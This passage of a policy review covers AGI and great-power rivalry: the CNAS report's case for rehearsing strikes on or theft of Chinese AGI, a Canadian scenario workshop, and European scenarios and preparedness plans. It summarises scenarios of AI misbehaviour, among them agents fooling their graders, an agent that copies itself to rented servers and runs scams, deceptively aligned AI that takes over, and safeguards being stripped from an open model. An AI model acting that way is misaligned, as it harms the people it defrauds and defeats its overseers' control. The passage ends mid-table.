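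In March 2026, Predd and colleagues looked for points that people on different sides of these debates could agree on. They identified two prerequisites, meaningful human control and enough stability among rival powers, which also suggest an order of priority among the five problems. They hope that starting from these shared needs will turn a polarized argument into work on specific plans.

Hendrycks and Mazarr could probably both accept this. Both want to prevent a war over AI and a loss of control. They disagree about whether threatening sabotage makes war less likely, a narrower question that intelligence officials and engineers could partly investigate. They could estimate how quickly one country could detect a large training run in another, and how long sabotage would delay it. The answers would also help Frelinger and Mueller, who need to know which parts of the American AI ecosystem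 are easiest to attack.

People who think stability comes from dominance share less of this agreement. An official could accept both prerequisites and still argue that only an unchallenged United States can keep the peace, which would justify racing to build AGI first. Predd and colleagues mean stability among several competing actors. If AGI gave one of them a sudden and lasting advantage, the others would have little bargaining power, and people's control over their own lives would depend largely on what the winner allowed.

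## The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI

Jacob Stokes doubts that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate its rivals. But in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, he advises the US government to rehearse ways to stop China from getting AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Within ten days, newspapers reported that a former White House official wanted Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centers.

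Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists instead of predicting when it will arrive. He calls his method "informed speculation", based on the history of US–China competition, international relations and global security. The two situations call for different policies. If AGI is imminent, a government can still try to get it first or stop someone else from doing so. If a rival already has it, the government has to accept that, copy the technology or try to disable it.

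He expects the push toward AGI to shape the rivalry "over the coming years and decades" if technological progress continues at its current pace or accelerates. That range is wide enough to include AGI in 2028 or 2045, so the report does little to help officials decide how quickly to spend money.

Press coverage soon dropped the stipulation. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) wrote that Stokes starts from the assumption that AGI is inevitable. A reader who believes AGI is inevitable has no reason to ask what the preparations would cost if it never came, but an official should ask this about a plan based on a stipulation.

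### Is China trying to build AGI?

Stokes considers whether China is pursuing AGI through four "lenses", or interpretations. He concludes that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up the government's list of AI priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be.

Other researchers give firmer answers. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI initiatives in Beijing and several provinces back to 2020. It finds targets linked to AGI in the AI+ plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025. Experts who assessed China's scientific literature for CSET concluded that the country is working toward AGI, as it publicly claims. By contrast, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government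 policy have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

These accounts may be compatible. Jamestown describes breakthroughs and diffusion as two pillars of Chinese policy that reinforce each other, so a plan to put AI into factories is weak evidence that Beijing has lost interest in AGI. Official vocabulary is a poor guide too, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest goal. Analysts could learn more from how China uses its chips. A country trying to reach AGI quickly would probably concentrate its best chips in a few huge training runs, while a country interested mainly in adoption would spread them among companies using existing models.

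If Stokes's mixed verdict is right, Chinese leaders who are undecided about AGI might commit to it after learning that Washington is preparing to use force to keep them from getting it.

### Five ways AGI could change the balance of power

Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to perform specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with other options, which he thinks could sometimes be unworkable. His five mechanisms are ways either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. He proposes limits on them to add some realism to a debate that "often veers into the fantastical".

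The first mechanism is faster economic growth, which depends heavily on what AGI costs to run. If an AGI system can do an engineer's job but uses $200 of computing power an hour, and the engineer costs $100, the system is a scientific achievement but brings no economic gain. At $10 an hour, companies would switch quickly, but the work AGI can't do would still limit growth. Suppose AGI does half of a country's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. Work that took 100 hours now takes 55, so output per hour rises by about 82 percent. Even infinitely fast AGI would only double it. Doubling output would still be an extraordinary gain, and good robots could raise the limit by taking on physical work.

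AGI could also give one country more influence over what people around the world read and believe. If students, journalists and officials in a dozen countries relied on one Chinese system for answers, its developer could gradually change what they learned about Taiwan. Competing systems would limit this power because users could compare answers. Stokes recommends limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offering alternatives compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily constraining other countries' choices. That condition is sensible because a government wary of depending on Beijing may not want to depend on Washington either.

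New military capabilities, the third mechanism, face many of the obstacles that RAND's study of warfare describes. AGI might design a better missile in a day, but factories would still have to build it.

Misalignment or loss of control could deprive the leading country of much of what it hoped to gain. If an AGI system running the leader's power grid were misaligned, the damage might fall mostly on the leader, while a rival with older software escaped harm. A system that spread across borders could hurt both. The risk to the leader gives the country in second place a reason to watch and learn before copying it.

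The last mechanism Stokes describes is AGI's downstream political effects. If AGI raised national income by 20 percent but put a tenth of the workforce out of work, a government that used some of the extra income to support those people might emerge stronger. One that did nothing could face enough unrest to weaken it abroad, despite its richer economy. Stokes recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society, at home and in other countries.

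One decision can have opposite effects through different mechanisms. Rapid adoption would speed up growth, but it would also put more people out of work at once and leave less time to find dangerous faults. Stokes acknowledges that all five mechanisms could work in complicated ways. Unless analysts can estimate the relative size of the effects, they could use the same list to explain an American victory or a Chinese one. The list is more useful for judging a reported breakthrough, because analysts can use it to ask what the new system does, what it costs to run, and who is using it.

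### The choices in four phases

RAND's eight scenarios mostly describe where the world might end up, while Stokes divides the path there into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it.

While the United States and China are both still pursuing AGI, they have time for policies that work slowly. Stokes wants the United States to balance near-term and long-term investments in AI, keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development, and create diplomatic channels with China and allies. An agreement may be easiest to reach in this phase because neither country knows which of them the deal would restrain more. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

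Once one country is close to building AGI, the passage of time favors it. Its rival can try to catch up, negotiate, or interfere before the leader finishes its system. The leader could reassure its rival by allowing inspections or promising to share the benefits, but it may prefer to hide its progress and work faster. Deterrence by sabotage is meant to work in this phase.

Sabotage probably becomes harder once one country has AGI. Wilkins quotes Stokes's suggestion that the "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", but by then the leader may have copies in several places and could use AGI to help defend them. However, the laggard now has a finished system to steal. The leader has to decide whether to share its technology, keep it secret, or press its advantage while it lasts.

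When both countries have AGI, neither can have a monopoly, but one may still be more powerful. If they have the same model but one has ten times as many chips to run it, that country can put ten times as many copies to work. Either country's accidents could also harm the other, so both would benefit from a quick way to explain that a malfunctioning system isn't an attack.

### If nobody can see AGI arrive

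Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". If progress is gradual, no particular event separates one phase from the next, and if it is hidden, a country could cross a clear threshold without its rival noticing. Hidden progress could also lead both governments to believe they were behind, and each would then consider desperate measures.

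Even fairly good intelligence could mislead a president. In an invented example, China has a 10 percent chance of being on the cusp of AGI in a given year. American analysts would warn of this 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false. In 100 such years, they would issue eight correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a warning would be right only 31 percent of the time. The analysts would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 20 percent to about 1 percent for nine in ten warnings to be right.

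Stokes recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to monitor than the work inside a laboratory. But a developer that found a much more efficient training method would need less of both, so analysts counting chips could miss a crucial breakthrough.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to the South China Morning Post. It also reported his concern that China could achieve a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps through advances in robotics and other embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world. CSET has found that prominent Chinese scientists doubt the wisdom of relying on large generative models alone to reach AGI. If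 they are right, the American agencies that watch giant data centers could be watching the wrong projects.

### Strikes, sabotage and theft

The South China Morning Post's report, which shares its headline with The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), said Stokes wanted the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures could stop China from achieving AGI first. The military options included attacks on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, and preventive attacks before China had one. Agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

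The report's summary recommends holding a scenario exercise on "when and how" the United States might intervene, which is less of a call for war than the headlines suggested. Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French technology site Developpez.com.

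His advice still seems at odds with his claim that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". If China would need years to turn AGI into power, the United States would have time to respond, and bombing a nuclear-armed country to gain a little more time would be extraordinarily dangerous. But his claim leaves dominance possible, and a government that thinks it unlikely can still want to know what it would do if the evidence began to point that way.

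The conflict is much sharper for a strike than for an exercise, as another invented example shows. In this example, Chinese dominance and a war with China would each be a loss of 100 for the United States. A strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping the Chinese program and a 30 percent chance of starting a war. If American intelligence is certain that China is about to achieve AGI, the strike makes sense only if AGI has a better than 60 percent chance of bringing dominance. If the warning is only 31 percent likely to be right, the strike doesn't make sense even if AGI is sure to bring dominance, because it would prevent an expected loss of about 15 but add an expected loss of 30 from war.

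So an official who agrees with Stokes about dominance should need an unusually strong reason to attack. The risk of losing control of AGI could be one, because an escaped Chinese system might harm Americans even if it gave China no advantage. But Chinese leaders have more reason to help prevent that than any other danger, so an American president could warn them and offer technical help before considering an attack. An American laboratory running the same risk would deserve as much scrutiny.

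According to Wilkins, Stokes writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, gives this some support, since Iran didn't go to war over it. But Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium, and US prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacking American banks' websites. China could respond with far more powerful cyberattacks than Iran's, and it might care much more about its AGI program than Iran did about the centrifuges.

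Theft fits better with Stokes's doubts about dominance. If the United States could copy Chinese AGI within months, China's lead would be short, and coming second would be tolerable. The United States could steal the trained model itself, or it could reverse engineer the model by asking it many questions and training a new one on the answers, which requires access to the system. American agencies would need enough chips to run a stolen model and would have to check it for hidden instructions before trusting it with anything important. Theft might be unnecessary if a Chinese company released the model openly, as several have done with earlier models.

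The South China Morning Post reported that Stokes thinks theft would be justified "legally and normatively" because of China's alleged history of stealing American intellectual property. He concedes that it has been decades since the United States organized its intelligence agencies to gather technological secrets. The normative argument is harder to accept without limits, because Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Taking a system to study its military uses might stay within that limit, but giving it to American companies wouldn't.

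### The case for and against preparing

An exercise could prevent a reckless decision. If advisers proposed bombing a data center a day after the president first heard about Chinese AGI, nobody would know how good the intelligence had to be to justify a strike or what China would do next. Players who had worked through these problems beforehand might conclude that no strike made sense. In RAND's games, officials repeatedly wished that someone had written a plan before the crisis.

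Stokes compares this work to the study of nuclear weapons, when officials had to learn how the technology worked and then work out its consequences for policy. Understanding how an attack on a data center would work could also help Americans defend their own. Data centers are already military targets, whether or not AGI is possible. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in March 2026, and such sites are hard to hide and physically vulnerable.

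The main argument against striking Chinese data centers is that it could start a war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, told the South China Morning Post that striking them because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, threatened that China would respond with missiles against the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese news outlet SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't set Chinese policy, but American planners could hardly expect China to confine its response to data centers, and an accurate exercise would have to include the risk of wider retaliation.

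An attack might also cause only a short delay. Suppose China has a million advanced AI chips, gives 250,000 of them to its AGI project, and obtains 500,000 more a year. American strikes destroy four-fifths of the chips in every data center, leaving the project with 50,000 and other users with 150,000. If the government gives the project all the surviving chips and all the new ones, it needs only about five weeks to get back to 250,000, though rebuilding data centers and power supplies could take much longer. Even if the project received only a quarter of the new chips, it would recover in about 19 months. To stop the program permanently, the United States would have to keep attacking or destroy China's ability to get chips.

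American officials also have to consider what Beijing would learn from their planning. The United States leads China by months in the most advanced AI models, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in the South China Morning Post. In Stokes's scheme, that makes China the laggard. Any argument for an American attack on a Chinese program that was about to succeed would also justify a Chinese attack on an American program today. Discussing strikes publicly may therefore give Chinese officials a reason to prepare and a way to defend their actions.

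The case for a quiet exercise seems strong, provided that China's responses are realistic and the players are free to reject every form of intervention. The case for a standing plan to strike is much weaker. Officials could hold the exercise, improve their intelligence and strengthen their own data centers without deciding that preventive war is acceptable.

Stokes wants policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing "either unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". He spoke shortly before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in Washington in late September, and said the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks constructive. Advertising a plan to steal China's AGI makes it harder to persuade Beijing to reveal anything about that AGI, although diplomats do negotiate with countries they spy on.

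### Advice that doesn't need AGI

Most of Stokes's nine recommendations would be useful even if AGI were decades away. Only intervention depends heavily on the belief that reaching AGI first is decisive.

| Recommendation | Value if AGI doesn't arrive soon | Dependence on AGI being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Balance near- and long-term AI bets | High; near-term uses still pay off | Low |
| Keep US resources and technology from aiding China's AI | Some; it could also slow ordinary military AI | Moderate; a bigger prize justifies higher costs |
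| Create diplomatic channels with allies and China | High; current AI can cause crises too | Low |
| Track inputs and performance thresholds | High; officials need to understand current models | Low |
| Rehearse intervention against a Chinese program | Small, apart from lessons for defense | Low for the exercise, very high for a strike |
| Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI | Some; the skills apply to other technologies | Low; AGI only has to be worth copying |
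| Limit authoritarian digital infrastructure | High; the infrastructure already exists | Low |
| Offer alternatives compatible with democracy | Some; current AI could meet many needs | Low |
| Cushion the effects on society | Some; weaker AI can also displace workers | Low |

Other CNAS work starts from AI that already exists. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) examines the national security risks of China's advanced AI. Daniel Remler led AI policy in the State Department's technology office before joining CNAS. American researchers can test a current Chinese model to see whether it helps hackers or contains hidden weaknesses, but they cannot test the future AGI that Stokes considers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) treats preparing for AI's risks as a present task, and much of that work can begin with models people already use.

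Officials have to make some decisions before questions about AGI are settled. In a September collection that included Stokes's report, CNAS (2026) also asked whether to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking technology and how to regulate increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. An open model can spread through American companies, or help a criminal, even if it is far from AGI. But the possibility of AGI could change how much a government is willing to sacrifice for chip controls, so analysis of these decisions can't be entirely separated from analysis of AGI.

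A commentary that CNAS (2025) republished from The Center Square that July was more impatient with the subject. It complained that AI laboratories' publicity encourages the belief that AGI is imminent, and that this belief brings them more users, data and revenue. It argued that the country lacked "evidence-based deployment and adoption strategies". Stokes's argument lends some support to this point, because a state that can't put AI to use would gain little from building AGI first.

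## Scenario exercises for Canada and Europe

Stokes writes for a government that might build AGI first or try to stop China from doing so. Canada and EU countries don't expect to be in that position. They have little influence over when AGI arrives, and a Canadian promise to slow down would hardly affect China's decisions. But they still have to decide how far to rely on foreign AI, what to defend against, and what to ask of the countries that build AGI.

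The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a group of Canadian defense researchers, argues that Canada should plan for AGI even if it won't build it. Of the four risks the group discusses, it argues that all but loss of control could become real before AI surpasses human intelligence. A weapon made with AI's help could kill people in Toronto wherever the model came from. This is a good reason for Canada to prepare for powerful AI, though a skeptic could accept it and still doubt that AGI is near. More than 30 Canadian members of Parliament and senators have gone further and called superintelligence a national security priority.

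### The exercise in Ottawa

On March 26, 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry spent a day in Ottawa discussing what AI might be like in 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes the futures participants were asked to consider and summarizes the discussion. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs CIGI's work on global AI risks, used to head strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

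The futures combine three uncertainties. AI could follow any of five paths, from no further progress to superintelligence by 2030. People might or might not be able to control it. There could be many leading developers, two, or only one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

In the "AI Stall" scenario, AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, and experts don't expect AGI before 2050, if then. Businesses, armies and criminals still adopt existing AI. One participant said that adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape".

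"Precarious Precipice" describes AI agents able to do work that takes a human expert several days, with AGI perhaps one breakthrough away. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind, but one that adopts it too quickly risks failures in critical systems and may gradually hand its decisions to machines. No country can safely choose a moderate pace alone, because its competitors may not do the same.

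The other three futures have superintelligence by 2030. In "Hypercompetition", rival companies or governments control two or more systems, and the main danger is war. In "Hyperpower", there is only one system, and whoever controls it could become a global tyrant. In "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), nobody controls the superintelligence, and it may destroy humanity to protect its own aims.

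Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out a future in which AI stays at roughly human level, because they think that stage would be very short. Anyone with one such system could run many copies at high speed and soon produce something far more capable. Their scenarios therefore exclude the long, uneven transition that Mazarr expects, in which governments would have years to adjust. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence built that soon. They included scenarios in which people can control it because some companies and policymakers are counting on that.

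Their main finding is that governments must prepare now for the full range of futures, including one in which a company or state develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. They don't predict that either will happen, but they argue that even a 5 percent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

The workshop adds little evidence that AGI could arrive within five years. The organizers chose extreme futures because they thought governments were neglecting them, and gave participants a background paper describing those futures before the meeting. The case for that timeline rests on the sources Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite, including company statements, prediction markets and the views of independent experts. The Privy Council Office's role shows that part of the Canadian government took the question seriously enough to spend a day on it, but it doesn't make the findings official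 policy. The published text also doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant.

### What a country outside the race can do

Some of the recommendations from the Ottawa exercise are ordinary security policy, such as defending computer networks and controlling access to equipment for making DNA. Others are much more ambitious. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want leading powers to agree on limits to military AI, perhaps including rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage". They want checks to keep any chief executive, political leader or country from taking control of the most powerful systems. They also want to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

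Canada can't enforce a worldwide ban on AGI. For governments in its position, the most useful advice is to prepare agreements that the United States and China could join later if they refuse to cooperate now. Canada led a similar effort in 1997 with the treaty banning antipersonnel land mines, which most countries joined but the United States, China and Russia did not. A land-mine ban can still save many lives without them, but an AGI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to build AGI. It would be valuable mainly as a finished draft that both governments could adopt if an accident frightened them.

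Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their policies into "no regrets" measures and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in particular futures. They suggest starting both kinds as soon as possible, because there may be no time later. This makes sense for emergency plans, but two of the bets conflict. One, meant for the AI Stall scenario, is to speed up adoption by removing regulations. The other, meant for Precarious Precipice, is an international limit on how much of society AI may automate. A government can draft both policies at once, but it can't fully carry out both.

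The discussion also showed how much Canada depends on the United States. Some participants called sole Chinese control of superintelligence "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and several counted on the United States as an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that alliance, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side, which gives Canadian officials nothing to act on. Yet several participants named nuclear war as the main risk of sole American control, because an adversary might attack before the American lead grew too large. One participant said the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest people held superintelligence.

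### Five futures for Europe

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. Each begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings. They follow events almost year by year, while RAND's scenarios mostly describe a final balance of power. The Centre presents them as plausible paths, not predictions.

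"The Plateau" combines slow progress with development spread across many players. Developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and open models help Europe start to catch up. Defense analysts conclude that AI won't provide a decisive military edge. In one ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the training run succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, unrestricted versions circulate online, and hackers use them for ransomware attacks.

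The first of those endings is the only one of the set's ten that is really about a stall in progress, and even it includes a lot of change. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the scenarios, states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". The Plateau's dates have already proved wrong, since neither AI progress nor investment had leveled off by late 2026, but a plateau could still come later.

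In "Big AI", progress continues and power concentrates in three American companies, which end up with about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI. One ending brings rapid growth and rising unemployment, as AI agents take over about 40 percent of cognitive work in the American economy. In the other, called "Silicon Blackmail", the EU tries to strengthen its data protection rules and the companies warn that they might leave. After months of negotiation, the EU backs down.

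In "Diplomacy," an AI agent called Nova, which a user has told to make quick profits, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. The accident frightens governments into cooperating. In the happier ending, a treaty requires developers to get licenses, and the signatories share the revenue from a 25 percent tax on the licensed companies. In the other ending, research on keeping AI under control falls behind, the United States and China suspect each other of cheating, and both start using their most powerful systems again.

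"Arms Race" begins with secret government projects in the United States and China. China steals American models, the two sides attack each other's power supplies, and a crisis over Taiwan follows. The scenario ends either in a war that AI systems fight too quickly for people to direct, or in a tense truce. Under the truce, European and other neutral auditors monitor data centers and chip factories. The EU then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and wins permission to build its own advanced AI.

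In the "Take-off" scenario, AI systems automate AI research and soon run most of the economy. Europe gives up trying to build its own AI champion and concentrates on using other countries' models. In one ending, people become healthy and rich but no longer really control events. In the other, AI systems that had only pretended to share human aims assassinate leaders and take over.

Europe can be a challenger, a dependent customer, a referee or a bystander in these scenarios, and its role depends heavily on what others do. This makes the set more useful to European officials than RAND's eight scenarios, where European laboratories appear mainly as partners in an American-led coalition. For example, officials can see that auditing experience could help Europe more during an arms race than a slightly better chatbot would.

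### The case for a European preparedness plan

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, examines how soon AGI could come, what it would do to international power, and whether Europe is ready. RAND Europe published it in December 2025 with the Centre for Future Generations, so the European work is less separate from the American work than it looks. Bengüsu Özcan and Daan Juijn helped write both the scenarios and the paper, so the paper's agreement with the scenarios isn't independent confirmation.

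Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work". They reviewed about 300 English-language sources. To estimate when AGI might arrive, they compared existing forecasts, including expert surveys, forecasting websites and mathematical models, and checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would clearly block progress. They consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window, though AGI could come earlier and the uncertainty is large.

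Negele and colleagues warn against judging progress by one product. They cite research suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Several releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the improvement less noticeable, and many people found GPT-5 disappointing. Some declared that AI had hit a wall. Negele and colleagues also describe the faults of AI in 2025, such as failing to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. Such faults are a reason to doubt that AGI had arrived, but they are little help in predicting how long it will take.

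European companies' AI models trail the best by six to 12 months, according to Negele and colleagues. This short lag doesn't mean that Europe is about to catch up, because a company needs far fewer resources to copy existing methods than to invent new ones. Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and attracts only a small share of AI funding, and few of the top researchers work there. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, which followed the paper, adds that industrial electricity, which data centers need, cost 158 percent more in the EU than in the United States in 2023.

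Governments also know too little about what the best systems can do. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's 2025 budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Negele and colleagues conclude that EU policy hasn't caught up with such statements. It is becoming more ambitious but remains fragmented, and Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

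As a remedy, they want von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modeled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. It would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies could prepare for rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable.

A report by a well-known author could get heads of government to discuss a subject most of them have avoided, but a report can arrive too late. The Centre for Future Generations describes a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI. The study came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models. An AGI report would need to be finished within months and then updated.

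### How this differs from the American work

The Canadian and European sets each include a future in which progress in the technology itself slows, unlike Stokes's report and RAND's eight scenarios. So does *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers. Its five futures range from slowing progress, with less disruption than expected, to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

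The difference probably comes partly from what each government fears. American planners worry about coming second, while Canadian and European planners have more reason to worry about spending heavily on a race their countries were never going to win. That mistake would be most obvious if AGI did not arrive. Still, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely and include it mainly to mark the lower limit of what might happen.

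The American exercises also assume that the players' government has far more power. In the RAND games that Smith and colleagues describe, players advise the US president and can recommend military action. When the Ottawa participants imagined a Chinese superintelligence, they mostly proposed diplomacy, such as joining other countries to press China for safe terms of use. Countries outside the race can offer help that neither rival would accept from the other. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that Europe could build secure data centers where independent auditors test American and Chinese models. But neither government seems likely to send its most valuable model abroad, so Europe might have to begin with less sensitive tests.

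The three groups also define success differently. In its scenarios, RAND mainly asks whether the United States gains power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask whether people everywhere avoid catastrophe, and Negele and colleagues want Europe to share in the benefits while staying free to make its own decisions. These goals can conflict. In RAND's New '90s, the most favorable future for the United States, Washington decides which countries get access to AGI. For a European government, that is very close to the dependence Negele and colleagues want to avoid, even if Washington treats its allies kindly.

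### Testing a European computing program

European leaders already plan to build more computing power. The proposed AI Gigafactories, a group of very large data centers, would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the European Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

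The Centre for Future Generations proposes "Special Compute Zones", where companies could get permits quickly and use existing grid connections, such as those of old coal plants. Permits can now take more than 48 months. A company that applied in December 2026 might still be waiting in December 2030, after the start of the window for AGI that Negele and colleagues describe.

The Centre rates more computing power as "critical" in Arms Race and Take-off, "essential" in Big AI, "important" in Diplomacy and "valuable" in The Plateau. These ratings aren't a very demanding test, and the stories themselves provide a harder one. High marks were likely because the Centre's evaluators chose 20 policies from more than 40 partly on the expectation that they would do well in every future.

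| Future | How more computing power would help Europe | What could make it disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Hospitals, companies and public agencies could run open models locally | Bigger training runs achieve little, and many models fit on a phone |
| Big AI | Europe would have a fallback if American companies threatened to leave | The companies also control the user data, cloud services and office software |
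| Diplomacy | Researchers could work on safety and on ways to verify treaties | Governments may not let outsiders study the best models |
| Arms Race | Essential services could keep running if Washington cut off its AI products | Data centers become targets, and war destroys chip factories in Taiwan |
| Take-off | Europe could put powerful open models to work quickly | The leaders' computing power grows so fast that Europe can't keep up |

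Big AI casts the most doubt on the idea that chips are enough. In it, Europe opens its Gigafactories in early 2026 with as much computing capacity as the largest American data centers, but its AI remains 12 to 18 months behind. Later, in Silicon Blackmail, Europe still gives in to the American companies.

Take-off shows how quickly a fixed investment can lose its value. In that scenario, the computing power developers use for training grows more than fivefold each year. If Europe began with a fifth of the leader's computing power and didn't expand, it would have less than 1 percent as much as the leader after two years. It could still run models others had released, but it would have no realistic chance of training the best one.

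Europe already builds Gigafactories in some of the stories, which makes it hard for an official to test the program by comparing the same future with and without it. GO-Science avoids this problem by leaving British government policy out of its scenarios, so that officials can add a policy and consider what changes.

More data centers also wouldn't necessarily make Europe more independent. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the computing demand in a later scenario that Juijn helped write is for running American models on American infrastructure. If that happened, Europe would provide land and electricity for services that American companies could still withdraw. The Centre accepts that foreign ownership is a problem for defense and intelligence work but thinks it may be acceptable for ordinary commercial use.

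Special Compute Zones therefore look like a better first step than a large public purchase of chips. Private companies would bear most of the loss if AI progress stalled. European governments could then pay for enough secure computing power to run essential services and test foreign models. That computing power would be useful in all five futures. Paying to train a rival to the best American model makes sense in far fewer, and only if Europe also gets the researchers, customers and cheap electricity it lacks.

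## How soon the frameworks assume AGI will come

Much of the frameworks' advice depends on when AGI arrives, but few of them include an estimated date. For example, a data center that takes four years to get a permit is a reasonable response if AGI arrives in 2038 but a poor one if it arrives in 2028.

| Framework | Date or horizon | How the authors treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre and Predd's five problems | No date; AGI is "plausible" | Left open |
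| Chorev and Predd | Events could force decisions this decade | Asserted as a possibility |
| RAND's eight scenarios | No date; AGI is possible and transformative | Stipulated |
| RAND's crisis games | 12 to 18 months ahead | Set by method |
| Abraham and colleagues' race model | No date; AGI may arrive in any round | Set by method |
| RAND's warfare study | No date; AI is already extremely capable | Stipulated |
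| Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout | Any length of transition | Left open |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Many small steps over a fairly long period | Asserted |
| CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* | Imminent or already here | Stipulated |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Ottawa exercise | 2030, with futures from a stall to superintelligence | Set by method |
| Negele and colleagues for RAND Europe | 2030 to 2040 is plausible | Estimated from forecasts and possible bottlenecks |
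| Zweibelson | Total disruption of war within a decade | Asserted |

Only Negele and colleagues worked out a date by reviewing evidence. Most of the other authors chose a horizon to suit what they wanted to explore, such as a near-term crisis or a neglected extreme. Most mentions of 2030 in these documents are therefore design choices rather than independent forecasts.

Few authors say how much warning there would be. In RAND's game, players first hear of a crisis after it has begun, while Mazarr expects years of visible progress.

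### Preparing without a forecast

Chorev and Predd try to avoid the dispute over dates. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody can know AI's exact path, so officials should compare strategies with humility. But they also wrote that officials, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI, need to be ready for events that could force decisions "this decade, if not during this presidential term", which ends in January 2029.

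This claim is about events that can happen before AGI, and it has held up well. Within a year, officials had to respond to such events whatever they thought about AGI. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and companies began to disclose that their models had broken into real outside systems.

An invented example shows why the forecast can matter so little. At the start of 2027, a government considers hiring a staff of AI experts and giving them secure communications and emergency plans. Preparing would take three years and cost $2 billion a year, and staying ready until AGI arrived would then cost $1 billion a year. If AGI came before the staff was ready, the country would lose $100 billion it could have saved. The government can start now or wait until 2032.

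| AGI arrives at the start of | Cost of starting in 2027 | Cost of starting in 2032 |
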